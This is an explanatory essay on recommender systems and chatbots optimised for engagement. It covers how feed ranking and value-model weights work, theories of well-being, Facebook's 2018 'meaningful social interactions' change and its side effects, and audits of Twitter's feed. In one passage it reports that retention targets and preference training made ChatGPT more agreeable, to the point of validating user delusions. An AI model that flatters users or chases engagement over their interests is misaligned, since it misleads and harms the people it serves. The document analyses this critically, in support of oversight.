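# Overseeing recommenders and AI assistants optimised for engagement, and modelling their users' well-being

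## How engagement ranking works and what well-being means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each person sees on a service, such as posts on a social network, videos, songs, news stories or goods in a shop. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, so it has to predict what the person wants, mostly from what that person and others have done before. Engineers call the record of what people do (clicks, likes, comments, viewing time, return visits) engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines it as behaviour that arises in the ordinary use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

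Under that definition, a behaviour can go along with value overall but not for some people, for some kinds of content, or once a system is strongly optimised to increase the behaviour. The same worry now extends to chatbots and other AI assistants, because the companies that make them also rely on users' approval and return visits. How large the gap between behaviour and value is, and who could detect it, depends on how the ranking works and on what it means for a person's life to go well.

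### One feed request

When someone opens Explore, the part of Instagram for discovering new posts, Instagram has to choose from billions of posts and load the page at once. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a funnel that narrows the choice in four stages.

Retrieval comes first and cuts billions of posts to thousands. One method uses two neural networks, called the "two towers". One network turns what Meta knows about the user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Training adjusts both networks until a user's list is close to the lists of posts that the user tends to like or otherwise engage with. The system then retrieves the posts whose lists are closest to the user's. Because the two networks run separately, Meta can compute the posts' lists in advance, but neither network can use data on how this user has responded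 to this kind of post, which is usually the most informative data. Other retrieval methods select trending posts, or posts similar to ones the user liked, saved or shared.

A lightweight ranking model then predicts which of the thousands of candidates a heavier model would rank highest, and passes on the top 100. For each of these, the heavier model predicts how likely the user is to click, like, ask to see fewer such posts, and so on. A formula combines the predictions into one score per post. A final reranking step applies rules that can remove or demote potentially harmful posts and stop one author from filling the page.

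Other large feeds follow the same pattern. Meta lists thousands of input signals and more than 100 prediction models for Facebook's feed, including one that predicts whether the user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey. The published code of X's "For You" feed (X, 2026) includes a model that predicts 15 actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. X's engineers have removed every hand-designed input signal and most of the system's rules of thumb, though some adjustments remain, such as one that lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, learns relevance from the user's engagement history alone, so engagement is both the model's input and what it learns to predict.

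### The value model

Meta calls the formula that combines the predictions the "value model". It multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for unwelcome actions such as "see less". To show how much the weights matter, this example uses invented numbers for two posts competing for the top of a feed. A like has a weight of 1, a "see less" has a weight of minus 5, and a comment has a weight of either 4 or 10.

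| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of "see less" | Score if a comment counts 4 | Score if a comment counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.355 | 0.475 |
| A stranger's angry post about parking | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.220 | 0.580 |

With the lower weight, the photos score 0.30 + 4 × 0.02 − 5 × 0.005 = 0.355 and come first. With the higher weight, the parking post overtakes them. The order flips when a comment is worth a little under 7.4 likes. If the engineers then raise the penalty for "see less" from 5 to 15, the photos return to first place, with 0.425 to the parking post's 0.380. The predictions stay the same throughout, and even perfectly accurate predictions would not determine how much a comment should be worth.

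Someone has to choose the weights directly, or choose a goal and let software search for weights that serve it. Meta describes the second approach for Explore, which has hundreds of adjustable parameters. Engineers choose a goal metric and limit how far certain other metrics may fall, and an optimisation program tests settings on live traffic, sometimes for more than a month. Meta calls the value model "our approximation of the value that each media brings to a user". The quality of that approximation depends on the goal metric, which is usually another record of behaviour.

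Outsiders seldom see the weights. Twitter, now X, released some of them in 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, cites an interpretation in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted as half a retweet. X's 2026 documentation gives the formula without the weights' values. Facebook's weights, which the company changed in 2018 to reward social interaction, became public through leaks.

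### Why platforms rank this way

Instagram and Twitter both gave up newest-first feeds as the default in 2016. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham writes that platforms make such changes mainly to improve retention, which is whether people are still using a service after a given time. Cunningham is a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety. Cunningham reports that in experiments, engagement-ranked feeds typically raise the long-run number of daily users by 1–9% and time spent by 10–99%, compared with chronological feeds. Engagement is a means to retention. Executives would give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention, but teams often get engagement targets because engagement is easier to measure.

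The public evidence for this is more limited than the companies' internal evidence, but it points the same way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms and collects evidence from papers and leaks. Twitter had kept a random group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

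These tests show that a full ranking system keeps people using a platform more than a nearly newest-first feed does, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from predicting engagement. The rankings also include many other terms, and the "chronological" feeds usually keep some quality filters. Nobody measured the effects on the people who write the posts.

More engagement does not always mean more retention, either. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and gave weight to viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. YouTube later demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed the comparison group's. Facebook ran the reverse test by removing many quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more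 active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

Cunningham explains such results with a small model. Say that each post has a level of predicted engagement, a level of quality (for instance, whether its headline is honest) and a "retentiveness", the amount that seeing the post adds to a user's later use of the platform. Put all three on a standard scale and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution. Let *a* be the covariance of engagement with retentiveness, *b* that of quality with retentiveness, and *c* that of engagement with quality. The best estimate of a post's retentiveness is then

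((*a* − *bc*) × engagement + (*b* − *ac*) × quality) ÷ (1 − *c*²).

As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is −0.2, where the negative value means that more engaging posts tend to be lower in quality. Engagement then gets a weight of about 0.33 and quality about 0.17. So a company that cared only about retention would still give quality half as much weight as engagement, even though quality's own link with retention is only a third as strong as engagement's.

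Well-being could replace retentiveness without changing the algebra, but the engineer would then have to know how engagement and quality vary with well-being, and logs of clicks and visits don't contain that information. Retention corrects some of the faults of clicks, because people who feel cheated by clickbait can leave. But it is only a partial substitute for well-being, because people also come back to things they would rather give up. Cunningham also notes that demoting nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics often lowers retention.

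Chatbots have no feed to rank, but they acquire similar goals through preference training and usage targets. In preference training, developers collect judgements of which of several replies people like better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind, so the model learns partly to produce replies that win approval in the moment. Usage targets then influence which version a company releases. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares more about whether users get done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It adds that OpenAI also tracks retention, meaning whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, says that daily and weekly return rates became the key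 measures of the product's success. Palazzolo and Drew's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* reported that OpenAI's leaders had hoped for 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025. A return visit alone is weak evidence of usefulness, since people may come back to an assistant that flatters them as well as to one that solves their problems.

### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in 1984.

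Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. It appeals to people because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone a lifetime of whatever experiences they most valued, none of them real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. The natural measure for hedonism is the momentary mood report, in which people say how they feel now or how they felt during the past day. OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, calls such feelings "affect" and advises short recall periods, such as 24 hours, because they give the most accurate answers.

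On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted this view partly because choices can be observed, whereas pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people. It is also the account closest to how a feed works, since a feed treats a click as a small choice. Parfit's case of addiction is an objection to the theory. Imagine a drug that is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but it produces a strong desire for itself every morning and severe suffering if that desire goes unmet. Someone who takes it will satisfy thousands of desires without their life getting any better. Defenders of the theory answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires one would have with full information.

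How to measure well-being depends on which version of desire theory one holds. Choice data suit the simple version. For desires about life as a whole, the usual measure is a survey question about life satisfaction, often answered on a scale from 0 to 10. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries included such a question in their national surveys. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, supports this pairing by arguing that equating well-being with life satisfaction amounts to holding a whole-life desire theory. Average ratings can change considerably. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026*, people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rate their lives almost a point lower than a decade ago, while the average for young people elsewhere has risen. The cause cannot be determined from these figures.

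Objective-list theories say that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. Critics find this elitist. Some defenders reply with a hybrid view, on which the items on the list count only when the person also enjoys or wants them. The measures that best match these theories are flourishing scales, which ask about several parts of life separately. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list covers positive emotion, engagement (meaning absorption in an activity, not clicks), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The OECD's version asks whether people find what they do worthwhile and feel competent and autonomous. These scales fit the theory only loosely, because they still ask how things seem to the person. A lonely man who regards a chatbot as a close friend may score well on relationships, but an objective-list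 theorist could still deny that this is a friendship.

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* rejects Parfit's scheme in favour of a broader one, and some views do fit Parfit's scheme badly. His scheme is still useful for reading experiments, because the instruments can give different results for the same evening. Someone who watches short videos for two hours may feel fine throughout, wish afterwards that they had gone to bed, and have missed a friend's call. The evening would look like a success on a mood report, but it might not on the other two instruments.

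### Preferences, proxies and Goodhart's law

Observers infer revealed preferences from what people choose or do, while stated preferences are what people report when asked. Mark Zuckerberg described a conflict between the two in 2018, when he said that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Stray and colleagues list reasons why behaviour may misrepresent what people want, including cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. There is also a dispute about whether welfare can be inferred from choices at all. Stated preferences have defects too. For example, Cunningham has found that people often rate misinformation as "informative".

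Both kinds of data are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure. A proxy can fail without anyone gaming it. If older people read more slowly, as in an example from Stray and colleagues, a system that treats reading time as a measure of satisfaction will overestimate their satisfaction.

A measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people start to aim at it, as when schools teach to the test. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. One way it can happen in a feed is through selection. A system that picks the few highest scores out of thousands will tend to pick posts whose scores overstate their worth. Consistent with this, an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "bad for the world" more often and "good for the world" less often than the average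 post.

The other way is that producers adapt. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied and reposted material that had already drawn high engagement. Cunningham's general explanation is that an honest publisher chooses the most clickable headline among the true ones, while a dishonest publisher chooses from all possible headlines, so the most clickable headlines will be false more often than average. Readers learn some scepticism, but the pattern persists because any intriguing headline might be true.

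### What an overseer can inspect

A regulator, an outside researcher or a safety team within the company can examine the system's outputs, its objective and the signals behind it, the company's internal experiments, and outcomes in users' lives.

Outputs are the posts a feed shows or the replies a chatbot gives. They are the easiest of the four for outsiders to get, through volunteers or test accounts. They can show that a child's feed contains diet videos or that an assistant praised a bad plan, but they are a poor guide to why. For example, Twitter users in the chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts than users with the ranked feed did. Because the ranking also included terms for quality, this difference doesn't show that predicting engagement reduces abuse. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, for this reason, one cannot infer the relation between engagement and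 quality directly from the posts users saw.

The objective is harder to pin down than the phrase "maximises engagement" suggests. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can pursue a metric:

- goals for a team or the whole company, such as daily users or revenue
- team goals over 6–12 months, which the company checks against a holdout group that did not get the new features
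- the numbers that decide whether to launch a feature, usually after a test of one or two weeks
- the weights in the value model

A company can rank by predicted clicks at the bottom level and aim for daily users at the top, so an overseer who obtains only the weights will miss most of what drives changes to them. Oversight is also harder when a company runs many models. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes a central registry of Instagram's production models, which the company built because minimum standards had become harder to maintain as the number of models grew.

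Internal experiments are the best evidence of cause and effect, because the company randomly assigns similar people to different versions of the system. Their results can depend heavily on how long they run. In Facebook's test without quality terms, the result changed sign between the first month and the second year. Internal experiments also cover only what the company chose to measure, and much of what the public knows about them comes from leaks and lawsuits.

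Well-being instruments measure outcomes, which are the hardest to connect to a particular design. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD, the typical spread of scores between people) after one to six months. By the usual formula, a test needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 to detect 0.01 SD. Few organisations besides the platforms can run the larger test. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and a feed with many diet videos may harm someone with an eating disorder while having no effect on most viewers.

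## Facebook's 2018 change to reward social interaction

In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed, the main page of posts that each user sees, to favour posts that would get people interacting with one another. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the reason was users' well-being. The change is the best-documented case of a platform promoting a behaviour because it believed the behaviour was good for people. It is so well documented largely because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents in 2021. They show how engineers turned the aim into numbers and what their colleagues later found.

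### The research Facebook relied on

A month before the change, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) set out the company's reading of the science in *Hard Questions*. They concluded that people tend to feel worse after a lot of passive use, such as scrolling through posts, while active use, such as exchanging messages and comments with friends, is associated with better well-being.

Only one of the studies they describe in any detail assigned people at random to the two kinds of use. In that study, University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends. In a study that Facebook ran with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts with others came to feel better supported, less depressed and less lonely. The link was stronger for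 exchanges with close friends, and broadcasting a status update to everyone wasn't enough.

Even in 2017, some of the evidence did not fit the distinction well. People who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, although liking a post is a small interaction. Students under stress got a boost from scrolling through their own profiles, which involves no interaction.

Later reviews have found little support for the distinction between active and passive use. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, collected 40 survey studies and found 36 ways of measuring the two. Most of the studies did not support the expected links. Godard and Holtzman (2023), in *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, pooled 897 results from 141 studies with about 145,000 participants. Most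 of the correlations were below 0.10, so one variable accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Godard and Holtzman did find that passive use was associated with worse emotional outcomes in general social media use, but not in groups.

More recent studies reached similar conclusions. Smout, Slade and colleagues (2025), in *Scrolling, Chatting, and Posting*, surveyed 3,205 Australian adolescents twice, a year apart, and found little evidence that changes in how often they messaged, posted or scrolled were related to distress or well-being. However, the survey measured use in days per week, and about 62% of participants were already viewing other people's posts every weekday at the start, so it couldn't detect an increase from one hour a day to four. Meier, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Active-Passive*, call the evidence for the active-passive model "surprisingly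 inconsistent" and recommend studying the messages themselves and the features of each platform.

*Does imitating the "hand-gesture dance" on social media reduce anxiety?* cites some contrary evidence, a meta-analysis of 78 studies in which communication and active use were associated with several indicators of well-being. So it remains plausible that a supportive exchange with a close friend does people good. The reviews mainly count against the broad distinction between active and passive use, which is unfortunately the one a feed can easily record.

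### How the score worked

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, such as requests for advice, and show them higher in the feed. It would also put posts from friends and family ahead of public content. Posts that goaded people into commenting would not count as meaningful.

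Internally, Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes an internal note from December 2017 with the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

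A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in the Wall Street Journal, gives the same points for likes, reactions and comments but different points for event replies.

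Facebook's staff had a little over a month to choose these weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that who was interacting mattered more than the type of interaction. They also used experiments, in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore reflect both what people found meaningful and what would get them to post again.

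Facebook had its own reasons for wanting more social interaction. According to Hagey and Horwitz, comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, original posts had been declining for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Some employees thought that keeping users and protecting their well-being went together. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," one said in a training video.

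A comment's points did not depend on whether it was kind. In an invented example, a friend's photo gets 40 likes and one long comment, all from friends and counted at full value, so it scores 40 + 30 = 70. A post about immigration gets ten long comments from strangers insulting each other. Comments from strangers count at only 0.3 of full value, but the post still scores higher, at 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90.

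Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society made a related criticism, telling Metz that the note did not mention asking users about the content of their posts or the comments they might leave. Facebook researcher Burke later worked on a survey that did ask what makes an interaction meaningful. *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today’s Media Landscape?*, by Litt, Zhao and colleagues, asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or tangible impact, which a five-word minimum can't detect.

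### Effects on use

At the end of January 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it had reduced time spent on the platform by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about 5%. The fall came in the last quarter of 2017, before the January change to its ranking, and Facebook attributed it to changes such as showing fewer viral videos.

Accounts conflict on whether people spent more or less time on Facebook after January 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had said it would. According to an internal note from November 2019, cited by Metz, time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018. Both could be right if people spent less time elsewhere in the app, but neither account gives figures that would settle this.

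On other measures the company got much of what it wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. In India, however, the company had found in April that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

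These are measures of use, and Facebook published nothing comparable about well-being. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe MSI as "an explicit proxy for well-being" and point out that no information about outcomes had appeared. The leaked findings on users' opinions are mixed. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen, but according to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

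### Outrage and reshares

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

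Facebook's own analysts found something similar, however. A November 2018 memo reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and a shocking story might attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other. But publishers don't need to know the cause to pursue clicks, and the memo predicted that some would maximise profits "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

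Political parties said they had already adapted to the change. In an April 2019 report, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties that have become more negative have a reason to blame Facebook. But they were admitting to behaviour that reflects badly on them, and the incentive they described follows directly from the points.

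Reshares made the problem worse. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A part of the ranking system called "downstream MSI" favoured posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares, so a post could rise in someone's feed because strangers were likely to react to it later.

### Changing the weights

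Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as five likes since 2017, before MSI existed. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces a message in which an employee asked whether this would produce more controversial than agreeable content. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it set the "angry" reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

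Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post had misinformed readers about the weighting. The Post's headline does suggest that Facebook singled out anger, when "love" got the same five points and was about 26 times as common. But giving the two reactions equal weight was a problem. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation and on low-quality news. Zuckerberg had encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, and the ranking then showed them more of it.

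When Facebook set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, but were just as active, so at least some of the harm had not been increasing engagement. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

Other repairs were harder because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. Halving a post's score was a standard penalty for harmful content, but it left these posts at the top of the feed.

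In the spring of 2020 Facebook removed downstream MSI for political and health posts, after finding in tests that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant judging the change by the same metric it was meant to fix. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

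### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook found that users more often rated widely seen posts "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe how a team responded with an experiment, training a model to predict which posts users would rate that way and then demoting those posts. Objectionable content became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

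The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

There is no public figure for how much the first version reduced sessions, and a fall in sessions doesn't show whether users were worse off. The survey question couldn't show this either, because it was about the world rather than the user's own life. Facebook could measure the harm to its own business quickly and precisely, but it had no equally good measure of the benefit.

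Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions.

### Meta's account

Facebook, now Meta, disputes that it knew about the harm and ignored it. Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* of selecting quotations from leaked material to make complex questions look simple. He wrote that some of the researchers' proposals had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits, and that the company could turn down some ideas without ignoring the research. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes,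 comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that when researchers later removed reshared posts from some users' feeds, around the 2020 US election, those users saw much less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. That supports the internal worry about reshares. But Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports that the feed changes in that project had no substantive effect on political polarisation, which supports Stone. Neither result is evidence about whether MSI made users' own lives better.

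Clegg also argued that research on social media and well-being was still young and unsettled. That is fair, but it is awkward for the company, which had cited the findings of that research to justify a change affecting some two billion people.

### Where the inference failed

The Carnegie Mellon result concerned one-to-one exchange and was strongest for close friends. In its score, Facebook extended the result to any comment of five words, with less weight for strangers. The company also had to assume that the link was causal. People may feel less lonely because friends write to them, but friends may also write to them because the friendships are going well. If the friendships explain the link, provoking extra comments won't make people less lonely.

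Even if friendly comments do benefit people, more comments can come with lower well-being, because rewarding comments changes which ones people write. As an invented example, suppose users exchange 100 comments a day. Eighty are friendly and each adds 1 unit of well-being, while 20 are hostile and each subtracts 2. The total is 80 − 40 = 40, an average of 0.4 per comment. The feed then starts to favour posts that attract comments, and publishers and political parties adapt their posts to it. Users now exchange 140 comments a day, of which 85 are friendly and 55 hostile. An analyst relying on the old average would expect total well-being to rise to 56, but it falls to 85 − 110 = −25.

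Each kind of comment has the same effect as it did before the reward was introduced. The reward has changed only the mix of comments, as one would expect from Goodhart's law. Even a strong correlation observed beforehand contains no information about the comments that the reward will produce.

The leaked documents support the claims that publishers and parties adapted to the change and that the ranking helped hostile posts to spread, but they don't establish that users' well-being fell on balance. To find out, Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes measuring well-being before and after a change and comparing the difference with that among non-users. A holdout group of users left on the old ranking would give a better comparison, since non-users differ from users in many ways. Facebook had the means to run such a test, as the directory of leaked documents in Cameron, Wodinsky and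 DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* includes an internal survey of a 2018 ranking holdout.

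## Asking users: the Twitter audit and surveys in ranking

Facebook promoted comments because it assumed comments were good for people. A more direct method is to show people the posts and ask which ones they want. Outside researchers did this on Twitter, now X, in an audit that needed no help from the company. Several platforms also ask their own users such questions and use the answers to rank posts.

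### The audit

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they would choose on reflection. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a site for paid online tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that covered the page while it recorded the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Comparing the two lists helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow.

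Participants then rated all of these tweets, mixed together in random order. They said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no". According to the preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), the task took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 usable surveys. About three in ten of the sessions that people agreed to are missing from the final data, because the extension failed or the person dropped out or failed an attention check.

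The table gives the main differences between the ranked feed and the newest-first feed. "Other side" means the reader's political out-group.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility of authors to their political opponents | +0.24 |
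| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers want such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers want such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The SD here is the spread between people's averages over ten or so tweets. This is narrower than the spread between single tweets, so the figures look larger than they would in single-tweet SDs. An earlier version of the paper reports that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed, and that 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%.

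Readers felt more of all four emotions with the ranked feed. The researchers had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for whether people come back. Because readers might misjudge an author's mood or politics, the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, and its labels showed the same pattern. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) independently found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

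The last two rows are the most relevant to whether engagement reflects what people want. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed greatly increases use, yet participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted its political tweets less. This is good evidence that the ranking did not follow users' considered wishes about politics. It doesn't show that people would be happier with the newest-first feed as a whole, because asking about single tweets can't measure what they value in a feed's overall mix.

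The sample also leaned young and Democratic. About 53% of participants were aged 18–34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The newest-first feed also partly reflects the ranking, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked people about their values instead of about tweets. It collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 and compared participants' own ratings of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values that a language model found in each post. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to express values they held, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the ranking tended to promote posts expressing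 values they held less strongly, with a correlation of −0.15. That correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a replication.

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well in this study, but replies did not. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, so a ranking that rewards replies shows them more posts to argue with. This is plausible, but the engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Values are also an imperfect guide to what someone wants to read, since a person who cares about nature may well want to see posts about its destruction.

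### Re-ranking by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of each person's twenty or so, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and its tweets were less partisan and less hostile.

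However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Twitter's ranking had shown people more tweets from their opponents than the newest-first feed did (16% of political tweets against 11%), although many of them were angry. People cut their opponents' tweets when they could choose what to see. The third feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

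This result doesn't prove that people reject opposing views as such. The pool held only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of the least hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. Suppose a participant says "yes" to six tweets, "indifferent" to nine and "no" to five. The six go into the feed, and the original rule fills the remaining four places at random from the nine. Picking the four least hostile instead gives a feed that scores just as well on the participant's own answers. However, this tie-break depends on someone at the platform deciding that hostility is bad, rather than on the user's preference.

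### From a few answers to a ranking signal

Because a platform can't ask every user about every post, it asks a small sample of users about individual posts, trains a model on their answers, and uses the model to predict what any user would say about any post. The prediction is then added as a term in the value model.

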